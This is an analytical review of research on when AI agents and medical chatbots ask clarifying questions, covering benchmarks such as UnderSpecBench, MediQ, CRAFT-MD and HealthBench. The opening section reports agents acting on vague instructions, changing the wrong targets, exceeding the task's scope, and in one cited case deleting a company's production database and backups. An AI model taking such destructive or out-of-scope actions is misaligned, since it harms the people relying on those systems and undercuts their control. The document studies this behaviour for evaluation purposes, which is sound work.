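A wrong guess matters most when it can't be undone. In 2026, an agent reportedly working on a test copy of a system deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company whose software was used by car-rental businesses. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this case as one reason for UnderSpecBench, which tests agents on routine software infrastructure work, such as deleting old code branches or changing how web traffic is routed. Each of the 69 tasks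 has 32 versions of its instructions, which vary in how clearly they state the action and its target. In half the versions, a mistake would do little harm; in the other half, it would affect others and be irreversible. Agents ran in containers without asking permission for each action, and a program checked what they had changed.

The severity of a possible mistake barely affected how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of the low-impact cases and 64.0% of the high-impact ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, asked in 42% of the low-impact cases and 47% of the high-impact ones. Leaving the target out of the instructions had a much larger effect. Agents that acted chose a wrong target 9.6% of the time when the instructions identified it exactly and 75.1% of the time when the instructions were vaguest.

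Ji and colleagues report that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, by changing the wrong thing or doing more than the task required. Those runs make up 27% to 46% of all runs. They tested only Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4, so newer or larger models may be more careful. The wording about severity may also have been too subtle, since it had only two levels while the other factors had four.

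The harness mattered here as well. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of Codex runs but 10.5% of OpenCode runs, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool, but they did not test this separately.

An agent may need permission for a dangerous action even when the request is clear. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) has 516 tool-use tasks, including some that require approval, some with missing details and some that are impossible. The best system completed 48.6% of them. But frequent requests for approval can make people careless. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts.

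### How often deployed agents ask

Real use differs from tests in which every task is missing information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the work between the agent starting and stopping.

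When Claude stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. It asked for missing credentials or access in 12% and for approval in 11%. Offering a choice can also clarify what the user wants, so 13% is probably an undercount of clarifying questions.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Unlike someone who builds a test, the company does not know what each user left out, so it cannot measure how often Claude should have asked but didn't. Claude also classified the reasons itself, and privacy rules prevented people from inspecting the underlying conversations.

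In a separate sample of nearly a million tool actions by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. That is one in 125, and a long task can easily involve more than 125 actions. The irreversible ones are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so the average across all uses is a poor guide to the risk in any one of them.

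## Turning medical exam cases into consultations

In medicine, asking the wrong questions can be as harmful as asking none. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl et al., 2026) illustrates this with two conversations that open with the same complaint, a headache that has lasted about three weeks. In one, the model asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision. The patient confirms these symptoms, and the model diagnoses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness if untreated. In the other, the model asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and wrongly diagnoses a tension headache.

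An ordinary exam question would not reveal the difference between these two models, because it would list the tender scalp and the jaw pain from the start. But thousands of exam questions with known answers exist, so researchers have turned exam cases into consultations by hiding most of each case until the model asks about it.

### From a complete case to a conversation

The conversion usually works like this:

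1. Select cases whose text contains enough information to settle the answer. For MedRoundsQA, Mohamed and colleagues dropped questions about treatment guidelines and cases that depend on an image.
2. Split each record into an opening, typically the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a hidden remainder.
3. Give the hidden part to a simulated patient, which reveals it only in reply to questions.
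4. Run each model on the same cases with the full record, with the opening alone, and with the opening plus the chance to ask.

The last step yields the full-information, starting-information and interactive scores, which show how much of the information gap the model closed by asking:

share closed = (interactive − starting) ÷ (full − starting)

The share is 0% if asking makes no difference, 100% if the consultation is as good as the full record, and negative if asking does harm.

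### MediQ and its rule for when to ask

In MediQ (2024), Li and colleagues applied this procedure to about 1,270 US licensing exam cases and 140 skin cases, testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3. When the prompt only gave the models the option to ask questions, every model answered most cases without asking any. Their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered from the opening alone. GPT-3.5, for example, fell from 45.6% to 42.2% on the exam cases, a drop of 3.4 percentage points, or about 7%.

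The researchers then separated deciding whether to ask from writing the question. At each turn, the model explains what information it has and what is missing, then rates its confidence in answering on a five-point scale. It does this three times, and a program averages the ratings. If the average reaches a set threshold, the model answers. Otherwise it writes a question, with its explanation as context. In one case, a patient had named some medications but not mentioned any history of liver disease. The model rated itself "somewhat unconfident" and asked about yellow skin, abdominal pain and dark urine.

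The explanation made little difference to when the model asked questions, but including it in the question-writing step improved the questions and raised accuracy. Asking every patient the same number of questions worked less well, and accuracy fell when that number was too high. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported results for the best one, so the scores below may be slightly too high.

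| Cases and model | Full | Starting | Interactive, with the rule | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam cases, GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 45.6% | 50.2% | 45% |
| Exam cases, Llama-3-70B | 84.7% | 58.5% | 60.9% | 9% |
| Skin cases, GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 53.6% | 59.3% | 20% |
| Skin cases, Llama-3-70B | 82.1% | 60.7% | 72.1% | 53% |

For GPT-3.5 on the exam cases, the calculation is (50.2 − 45.6) ÷ (55.8 − 45.6) = 4.6 ÷ 10.2, or about 45%. In their text, Li and colleagues report 51.2%, and they also report that the best system scores 12.1% above the starting-information score and 22.3% above the plain option to ask. All three figures imply an interactive score of about 51%, not the 50.2% in their table, so the figures in the text may come from a different run.

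Llama-3-70B gained only 2.4 of a possible 26 points on the exam cases, which could be chance. The researchers developed the rule mainly with GPT-3.5, so it may have suited that model better. The order of the two models reverses on the skin cases, but with only 140 cases each score has a standard error of three to four points. Closing a large share of the gap also doesn't mean that a model consults well. GPT-3.5 closed almost half of its gap on the exam cases and still scored lower than Llama-3-70B did without asking any questions.

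In *MeDxAgent* (2026), four agents working together on a diagnosis recovered a similar share, 52.3%, of the gap between a baseline and full information. That figure is comparable with MediQ's only if the baseline does about as well as a model that asks no questions.

### How much accuracy models lose in later tests

CRAFT-MD, from the same period as MediQ, had 2,000 cases, mostly from US licensing exams. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* that GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis from four options in 82.0% of cases when given the full text and 62.7% after a conversation. AgentClinic, another early test, had 457 cases. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in a comparison in *KlinikeBench* that AgentClinic gave models 20 turns, let them order tests and scored only the diagnosis.

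Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, modelled their simulator on the clinical skills exams in which medical students examine a trained actor. They tested 15 models on 468 cases, divided equally among six areas of medicine. Each model could make one request per turn, for up to ten turns, asking for the patient's history, a physical examination or a particular test. Average accuracy was 48.1% when models were given the full record and 35.3% when they had to request information in the consultation. The researchers report this as a 12.75% drop, but the figure is in percentage points, and the models lost more than a quarter of their accuracy.

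In MedRoundsQA, models had up to 20 turns and no answer options. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* instead of exam questions. The model starts with one sentence about the patient and has 50 turns to ask questions and request examinations, laboratory results and scans.

| Test | Models tested | Drop from full record to consultation (points) |
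|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 4, including GPT-4 | 8–21 with answer options, 10–22 without |
| Zhan and colleagues | 15, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B | 8–24 |
| MedRoundsQA | 15, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 | 13–39 |
| Hx2Dx | 7, including GPT-6 Luna and GLM 5.3 Flash | 25–37 |

Every model in the table lost accuracy, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the test. Zhan and colleagues' simulator copies the relevant part of the record word for word, so one request for the "history of present illness" can reveal a long passage, whereas MedRoundsQA's patient replies in a few sentences. This difference in replies probably explains some of the gap between the two drops. Ravenda and colleagues also count partly correct diagnoses as successes, while Zhan and colleagues don't.

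CRAFT-MD also has a starting-information score, based on the patient's first description alone, which shows whether a model's questions helped. GPT-4 scored 52.0% on this measure, and asking questions closed about 36% of the gap between that and its score with the full case. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, scored slightly lower after asking questions (42.6%) than before (44.8%).

### Guessing from the opening and the options

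A model can do well on these cases without asking anything. Huang and colleagues showed that Qwen3-30B got roughly 60–70% right from the opening alone. Part of this accuracy comes from medical knowledge, since some diseases are far more common than others at a given age, and much of it comes from the answer options.

Li and colleagues measured this by removing the patient altogether. Given only a question such as "What is the best treatment for this patient?" and its options, Llama-3-70B was right 46.3% of the time. Random guessing among four options would give 25%. Its full-information score of 84.7% on the exam cases then breaks down as follows:

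| Source of accuracy | Points |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 |
| The question and its options | 21.3 |
| Age, sex and main complaint | 12.2 |
| Everything the model would have to ask for | 26.2 |

Less than a third of the score depends on the hidden facts. For GPT-3.5, they account for 10.2 of 55.8 points, or 18%. A model could therefore get much better at asking questions and raise its final score by only a few points.

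Taking the options away removes much of this advantage. GPT-4's starting-information score on CRAFT-MD fell from 52.0% to 13.3%, and its full-information score fell from 82.0% to 48.6%. The gap widened from 30 to 35 points, which leaves more room to measure the effect of questions. GPT-4 closed 37% of the wider gap by asking questions, almost the same share as with options. Without options, Mistral 7B's questions raised its accuracy slightly, from 5.6% to 6.6%, instead of lowering it.

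Mohamed and colleagues found that removing the answer options lowered accuracy by 10 to 26 points even when models had the complete case. A consultation without options therefore needs to be compared with a full-information score also measured without them. Comparing it with a published multiple-choice score will make the consultation appear to reduce accuracy far more than it does.

A model can still guess the right diagnosis when the question is open-ended. Zhan and colleagues required models to support each diagnosis with three pieces of evidence from the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the exact diagnosis in 49.4% of cases but gave full support in only 42.5%. The researchers conclude that about 7% of its cases had a correct but poorly supported diagnosis, but the true share could be higher because some of the fully supported diagnoses may have been wrong. Both scores were assigned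 by DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the 15 models tested.

To rule out guessing, as Huang and colleagues' logic tasks do, a medical test would need several patients with the same initial complaint and different diseases, but exam questions rarely come in such sets.

### Facts that a conversation cannot supply

A drop also overstates how poorly a model asks questions if the full record contains facts that the model had no fair chance to obtain. CRAFT-MD's prompt told the model to ask about symptoms, medical history, medications and family history. One of its cases concerns a man in intensive care with a sudden rash, and the record notes that his blisters broke only under firmer pressure. A doctor would learn this by touching the blisters. The patient might not know it, and the prompt gave the model no reason to ask about it.

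Newer tests deal with this by separating what patients can report from what doctors have to find out. In Hx2Dx, the patient's script contains only what a patient could plausibly say, and a second program supplies examination and test results. This is a better design, but a model can now lose accuracy by failing to order a scan, and ordering scans is a different skill from asking the patient good questions. Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that the full record also includes tissue samples and other late results that may practically reveal the diagnosis.

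Some models may also have seen the cases during training, since Hx2Dx uses reports from 1992 to 2026. A model might recognise a famous case from its full text but not from a one-sentence opening. That would raise the full-information score more than the interactive one and make the drop look larger.

A less obvious problem is that the person who wrote up the case usually knew the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to pick from 50 groups of diagnoses. The models were right 25.4% of the time with a reconstruction of what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, 39.7% with a summary of the kind benchmark builders use, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge notes. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every description left these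 gaps unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records lacked a doctor's notes from the first interview, where some of the extra facts would have come up. They also used hospital records rather than exam cases, and fairly small models. But exam writers also know the answer, and they include details because those details matter. A model that reads the full case benefits from this selection, while a model that has to ask questions must work out which details are important.

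MTDiag addresses the related question of whether the patient would be chatting with a model at all. It combines 1.3 million synthetic cases with records of about 68,000 emergency patients and 415 published case reports. Chouayfati and colleagues removed emergency patients who arrived by ambulance, reported pain above 8 out of 10 or fell into the most urgent category. This makes the cases more realistic as conversations, but a good score would provide little evidence of how a model handles emergencies, where a missed question may do the most harm.

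### Stopping early and gathering too little

Mohamed and colleagues report that models ended between 45% and nearly 100% of consultations before the 20-turn limit. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians using the same interface averaged 7.3 turns, compared with 12.3 for five language models. The physicians were right in 48% of cases and the models in 27%. In the main experiments, extra turns made the models' questions more relevant, but accuracy levelled off after about 6 to 12 turns.

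The amount of information gathered doesn't explain the differences between models either. Kimi K2.5 had the highest accuracy in consultations, 41.9%, after obtaining only 14% of the facts in the record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obtained 30% of the facts and was right in 24.7% of cases. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the share of facts obtained and accuracy is close to zero, at about −0.14.

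This does not mean facts are useless, because the models also differ in medical knowledge, and Kimi had the highest accuracy with the full record too. The measure also gives every fact equal weight, so a question about an irrelevant childhood illness counts as much as one about chest pain. A better test of whether information helps would compare several consultations by the same model on the same case and count only the facts that distinguish the likely diagnoses.

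Hx2Dx consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than successful ones, so the results also don't support the idea that models simply end consultations too soon. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet their accuracy differed by 22 points. Zhan and colleagues attribute part of the drop they found to premature diagnosis, but they limited models to ten requests, so some may have run out of turns before they had the information they needed.

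### Asking badly or using the answers badly

Even a model that asks good questions has to piece together facts scattered across a long conversation. A tester can check whether the model struggles with this by rewriting its conversation as a paragraph and asking for the diagnosis again. The paragraph contains no new facts, so any improvement must come from better use of the facts the model already had.

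Removing repeated questions and rewriting the rest as a paragraph raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in MediQ by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above its score without questions. The model had gathered useful information but had not benefited from it in dialogue form. In CRAFT-MD, a summary restored 4.2 of the 19.3 points that GPT-4 had lost on cases with answer options, and 8.7 of the 21.1 points that Mistral 7B had lost. Without options, the summary made no significant difference to GPT-4, so most of its loss probably came from facts it never obtained.

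In a different experiment, Ravenda and colleagues took the conversations of GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate model in their consultations, removed its diagnoses, and had the other models continue them.

| Model | Full record | Own consultation | GLM's consultation | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% | 15% |
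| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% | 71% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% | 65% |

The three weakest models regained about two thirds of their losses, which suggests that poor questioning was their main problem. The experiment probably overstates the effect of poor questioning somewhat, because GLM's conversations included its written interpretations of scans and other images, so the weaker models received some of its medical judgement along with the facts. Its choice of questions may also have hinted at the disease it suspected.

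The result for GPT-6 Luna is harder to interpret. It diagnosed about as well from GLM's conversations as GLM did, but scored 28 points lower than it did with the full records. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to evidence that GLM never obtained. That is plausible, but GPT-6 Luna may also have had trouble using a long dialogue. Rewriting GLM's conversations as case summaries would help separate these explanations.

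Other evidence points more strongly to problems that arise after the model has asked its questions. Mohamed and colleagues reviewed 943 wrong diagnoses by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 40%, the model hedged or recommended further investigation instead of committing to a diagnosis, even when it had enough evidence. In 30%, it never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive. In another 13%, it named only a broad type of illness. Hx2Dx might have counted some of these answers as partly correct, and therefore as successes. The two studies' findings about the main weakness may differ partly because they grade vague answers differently.

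### Results for the strongest models

Hx2Dx tested seven models, none of which was among the strongest of 2026. KlinikeBench, from September 2026, tested some of the strongest on 333 cases written by clinicians. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly, and GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 87.4% correctly. A score with full information can't exceed 100%, so having to ask could have lowered the two Claude models' scores by at most 9.3 points on these cases, while the smallest drop in Hx2Dx was 24.8 points.

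The cases may account for much of this difference. Clinicians wrote KlinikeBench's cases by starting from a disease and choosing from its known symptoms, whereas the *New England Journal of Medicine* tends to publish unusual or confusing cases. Running Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra on Hx2Dx would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

For five other models, Fang and colleagues compared diagnosis through consultation with diagnosis from an intake sheet, which lists the complaint, its severity and duration, and the patient's medical history, medications, allergies and family history. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in the consultation than with the sheet. This is consistent with the losses in other evaluations, because the sheet is closer to a detailed opening description than to a full record. It has no test results, whereas the model could order tests during the consultation.

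DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, fell from 63.9% with the sheet to 29.4% in the consultation. It raised 88% of the topics that the clinicians had marked as essential, so deciding what to ask was evidently not its main difficulty. It may have struggled with the benchmark's command-line tools, which it had to use to question the patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. A related model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had the smallest drop of any model in Hx2Dx, which used a different interface.

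## Grading the questions in a medical consultation

A model can ask about the right topics and still get the diagnosis wrong, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro often did in KlinikeBench. It can also get the diagnosis right after asking few or no questions. *Doctorina MedBench* (Kozlova, Salavei and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 the openings of 254 invented patient cases and told it only to imagine being a doctor and make a diagnosis. GPT-5 usually answered at once, averaging 0.66 exchanges with the simulated patient per case, yet it named a correct diagnosis in 86.6% of cases. The openings evidently contained much of the information it needed. GPT-5 could also list several diagnoses, and only one had to be right.

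The developers' system, Doctorina, questions the patient before it answers. It averaged 11.85 exchanges and was right in 91.3% of cases. That is about 12 more correct diagnoses than GPT-5 for 2,842 more exchanges, so a tester who looked only at diagnoses might conclude that taking a history is hardly worth the extra exchanges. The lead is also uncertain because the comparison leaves out six cases that Doctorina didn't finish. If those count as failures, the lead could shrink from 4.7 points to about 2. Doctorina was also better at listing alternative diagnoses and recommending treatment, but GPT-5 hadn't been instructed to do either.

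Each case record includes the main questions a doctor should ask, but the published results give only the number of exchanges, not how many of those questions each system asked. The safety score doesn't measure this either, because it is based on treatment advice. GPT-5 passed on safety in 98.8% of cases while asking almost no questions.

History-taking matters more in a real clinic than these figures suggest. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and taking the history agreed with the final diagnosis. The paper argues that a model can miss a warning sign before anyone has formulated the medical problem, so testers should measure performance at this stage directly instead of inferring it from diagnostic accuracy.

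Chouayfati and colleagues propose several measures that would tell their two headache conversations apart. One scores whether the model asked about symptoms that distinguish the diagnosis it reached. Another credits a diagnosis only if that score is high enough, so a lucky guess scores zero. A third detects anchoring, where every question fits a single suspected disease. This check matters because a model could score well by thoroughly investigating the wrong disease, for example by asking about stress and screen time, which fit a tension headache.

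### A sample rubric for chest pain

Suppose a 52-year-old woman writes that she has had chest pain on and off for a week but has none now. According to her record, the cause is acid reflux. Two models question her.

In consultation A, the model asks when the pain began, how long it lasts, whether meals make it worse, which foods bring it on, and whether the patient has tried antacids. She says that it began a week ago, burns for an hour after dinner, is worst after spicy food, and eases with antacids. The model diagnoses acid reflux.

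In consultation B, the model also asks about timing and meals. Between those questions, it asks whether climbing stairs brings on the pain, whether the pain spreads to her arm or jaw, whether she gets breathless or sweaty, and whether she smokes or has heart disease. She says no to all four, and the model diagnoses acid reflux.

The rubric below is an invented example, not clinical guidance. Its items draw on the kinds of question in MedDialogRubrics, such as those that ask the patient to describe the symptom, check for emergencies or help rule out other diseases.

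| The model asks about | Points available | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the pain began and how long it lasts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whether exertion brings it on (must ask) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Whether it spreads to the arm, jaw or back (must ask) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Breathlessness, sweating or fainting (must ask) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Signs or risks of a blood clot, such as a swollen leg | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heart disease, smoking and other risks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
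| The effect of meals or lying down | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Current medicines | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **4 (22%)** | **15 (83%)** |

Both models get full marks for the diagnosis. But a woman with both heartburn and heart disease could have given the model in consultation A the same answers, and it would have missed the heart disease, which is the more dangerous problem.

The total can also hide a serious omission. A model that asked about everything except breathlessness, sweating and fainting would score 15 out of 18, the same as B. A tester can make such an omission visible by reporting separately whether the model asked every must-ask question. Graders can also disagree. One might count A's question about antacids as asking about current medicines, which would raise A's score to 28%.

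### Scoring a single reply

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has the best-known medical rubrics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 scenarios covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. The doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all, or nearly ten per conversation. Some criteria add points, and others subtract them for faults such as harmful statements. A judge model checks the reply against each criterion, and the score is the share of the available points that the reply earns.

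One of the seven themes is context-seeking, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as testing whether the model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Knowledge to Care*, give the example of a parent who asks how often a newborn should be vaccinated. The model needs to ask which country the family lives in and which vaccines the baby has already had. Physicians reviewing replies for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when a user asked about an assumed illness, such as lymphoma, the model discussed that illness without first asking about other symptoms.

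HealthBench grades a single reply rather than a whole consultation. Gong and colleagues list it as a multi-turn benchmark, while *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026) lists it as single-turn. Both labels make sense, because the conversation may already contain several turns but the tested model writes only the next one. The benchmark can therefore show that a model asked the parent for the country, but not whether it would have used the answer, asked a sensible second question or known when to stop asking. A model may also do best by putting every question into one message, since it can't send another.

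Context-seeking looks like one of the harder themes. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, on HealthBench questions. They received 35.2% of the available points on context-seeking, compared with 62.0% on emergency referrals and 47.1% on responding under uncertainty. Only global health was lower, at 19.5%. Inaccurate or harmful content was about as rare on context-seeking questions as on emergencies, so the low score probably reflects missing content more than false statements. These figures are weak evidence about chat models because search summaries are not designed to ask users questions, and the scores cover only the criteria for accuracy and completeness.

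OpenAI said in 2025 that its latest models outperformed doctors on HealthBench. It now says that GPT-5.4 beats doctors on the successor, HealthBench Professional, even when they have unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubrics for each example. A high score on HealthBench Professional is not evidence that a model can take a history, though, because its tasks are ones that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. The abstract of *HealthBench Professional* lists three kinds: consulting on a patient's care, writing documents and doing medical research. A clinician can leave out details too, but has usually already questioned the patient.

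### Must-ask lists for a whole consultation

Gong and colleagues' MedDialogRubrics, from January 2026, grades the full history. It has 5,200 synthetic cases and more than 60,000 rubric items, or about 12 per case. A language model drafts the items from the case and from medical guidelines. A second model scores the drafts, and a further check rejects any that leave out the warning signs the guidelines require. Three clinical experts then vote on every item, and an item stays only if at least two vote to keep it.

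The tested model questions a simulated patient for up to 12 turns. For each item, a judge decides whether the model asked about it, and the score is a weighted share, as in the chest-pain table:

score = importance of the items asked about ÷ importance of all items

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the four models, reaching about 52% after nine or ten turns. GPT-5 started more slowly, at below 30% by turn 4, but kept improving and overtook DeepSeek-R1, which levelled off near 40%. Qwen3-235B stayed at around 30% to 35% however long the conversation lasted.

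Gong and colleagues conclude that even the best model misses nearly half of the critical items. That may be right, but they also describe the plotted figure as precision, which would make it the share of the model's questions that match the list. A model with 52% precision could cover most of the list or very little of it. With about 12 items per case and a limit of 12 turns, a model that asks one thing at a time also has no room for sensible questions that are not on the list.

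### Matching the questions clinicians wrote

A tester can collect the questions that clinicians asked and count how many the model also asks, instead of writing a rubric. *Follow-up Question Generation For Enhanced Patient-Provider Conversations* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) does this for messages that patients send to their doctors online. In one example, a 55-year-old man with lung cancer writes that he has been "feeling off" and losing his hair. The reply tells him that hair loss is normal during chemotherapy, then asks what he means by "feeling off" and whether he has had a fever, headaches or diarrhoea.

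The researchers used 150 real messages and 250 partly synthetic ones. The replies to the real messages contained 514 questions, and nine doctors, nurses and medical residents wrote more than 2,300 questions for the partly synthetic ones. Their system, FollowupQ, has several copies of a language model examine the message and medical record from different angles, such as medications, the timing of symptoms, and the best and worst possible diagnoses. The main score is the share of the clinician's questions that the system also asks. The table shows results for the real messages, all with the small model Llama3-8b.

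| Method | Questions per message | Share of the clinician's questions matched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 11 | 35% |
| Prompt asking for 40 questions | 30 | 40% |
| FollowupQ | 36 | 62% |
| FollowupQ, duplicates removed | 22 | 57% |
| FollowupQ, cut to ten questions | 10 | 42% |

For 34% of the messages, FollowupQ's full list covered everything the clinician asked, compared with 15% for the prompt asking for 40 questions. Gatto and colleagues therefore report that providers need to send 34% fewer follow-up messages with FollowupQ. This is a projection, since no patient received the questions. It assumes that patients would answer all 36, whereas the clinicians asked an average of 3.4. A list of ten is far more practical, but it reduces FollowupQ's lead over the ordinary prompt from 27 points to 7 and would also save fewer messages.

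The score does not penalize long lists. Gatto and colleagues defend this, arguing that extra information helps the provider and that another clinician might have asked different questions. Both points are fair, but an unwell patient has to answer all the questions. In Sun and colleagues' tests on the partly synthetic messages, Claude Sonnet matched 53% of the clinicians' questions when it wrote ten and 72% when it had to write 40. The clinicians had written about nine questions per message, so the 30 extra questions matched fewer than two more of the clinicians' questions.

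Comparing systems at the same list length is fairer. When Sun and colleagues added a database of links between symptoms and diseases, Sonnet's match rate with 40 questions rose from 72% to 81%, a gain that cannot come from asking more questions. They also converted 1,498 HealthBench cases into weighted lists of about five questions each. On these cases, adding the database raised Sonnet from 64% to 72% with 20 questions allowed.

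### Rewarding shorter consultations

Other tests penalize models for asking more questions. *A benchmark for evaluating diagnostic questioning efficiency of LLMs in patient conversations* (Aperstein, 2026) presents Q4Dx, which has synthetic cases in three versions that reveal 100%, 80% or 50% of the symptoms. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini play the doctor and the patient, and the doctor model updates its diagnosis as it learns more. The benchmark measures whether the first diagnosis is correct, how many questions the model asks on average before reaching a correct diagnosis, and how quickly its diagnoses get closer to the correct one.

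These measures favour models that reach a diagnosis quickly, but they can also reward a dangerous shortcut. Consultation A reached the right diagnosis in four questions and B needed six, so A would look more efficient. B's question about exertion would count only as a delay, because the answer was no. Efficiency is therefore useful for comparing consultations only if they all cover the must-ask questions.

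Masuda and colleagues build limits into the scoring instead. In their ten stroke-related cases, a model may ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and loses points for using medical jargon or combining unrelated questions. In an emergency, the score also depends on whether the model stops taking the history early enough to begin treatment. The history and the actions that follow are worth 50 points each. A life-threatening mistake in either half reduces that half's score to zero, so good marks elsewhere are less likely to obscure it.

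The two halves were scored separately, and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 71.0% for its actions but only 46.8% for its history. Across 16 models, those that asked more questions in the non-emergency cases tended to take better histories, with a correlation of 0.65. Clear exceptions included Qwen3-Max, which used all 20 questions and scored 61.0%, and Kimi K2.6, which averaged 16.5 questions and scored 52.5%. Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score, 87.4%.

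*The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) also introduces a benchmark, MAQuE, which has 3,000 simulated patients and separate measures for the quality of the questions, their efficiency and the patient's experience. Long answers are a problem for rubrics in general, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. According to the model directory LLM Reference, the standard score for HealthBench Professional is adjusted for length.

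### When judges and physicians disagree

Most of these scores depend on a judge model. For MedDialogRubrics, Gong and colleagues compared three judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, with clinical experts on 300 cases. The judges' majority verdict matched the experts' with an F1 score between 75% and 79%, and accuracy was similar. If about a quarter of verdicts are wrong, a case with 12 items contains roughly three errors. Random errors largely average out over thousands of cases, but a judge's consistent preference for one model's style does not. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the models being tested.

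FollowupQ's judge has the simpler task of deciding whether two questions ask for the same information. Its agreement with one experienced family doctor was 0.87 on 100 pairs of questions. But even rare mistakes can add up on long lists, because the judge compares each of the clinician's questions with every question on the list. If it wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, and these errors were independent, a clinician's question that is missing from the list would have about a 10% chance of a false match on a list of ten and about a 30% chance on a list of 36. Part of the advantage of long lists could therefore come from the judge's errors.

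Physician graders avoid these problems but introduce others. In the stroke benchmark, one neurosurgeon played every patient and graded every model, and he knew which model he was talking to. For Doctorina MedBench, Kozlova and colleagues never checked the automatic grader against independent physicians. They also kept no full record of where the physicians reviewing the cases first disagreed, so nobody can calculate how consistent those physicians were.

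Physicians' lists of questions vary with the circumstances as well as with the person. In Gatto and colleagues' data, clinicians asked an average of 3.4 questions when answering real messages at work and 9.3 when writing questions for the study. The researchers suggest that clinicians wrote more questions for the study because they had more time and knew that others would examine their work. A model that asked nine good questions could therefore match a list from the study perfectly but seem to ask too many when compared with the real replies.

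A score such as 62% is hard to interpret, because no clinician would match another's list completely either. A tester could have two clinicians write questions for the same patient and score one list against the other. If they matched only 60% of each other's questions, a model that scored 62% would agree with a clinician about as well as another clinician does. Must-ask questions need a stricter standard. If one of three experts wants to delete a question about blood clots and the other two want to keep it, the vote settles whether it counts towards the score. The tester should still record the disagreement, because a model that leaves the question out may be following a defensible medical opinion.

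## Weighing what a question is worth against what it costs

In a real conversation, a question's importance changes with every answer the patient gives, and each further question takes time. A must-ask list doesn't account for this because it gives each question a fixed importance. A tester can instead calculate a question's value at a given moment, either by how much uncertainty it removes or by how much it improves the decision. These two calculations can rank the same questions differently.

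### Information gain and value of information

Suppose a patient's symptoms have four equally likely causes. One is an emergency, and the other three will pass without treatment. The model must either send the patient to hospital or advise staying at home. It loses 100 points for missing the emergency and 10 for a needless hospital visit.

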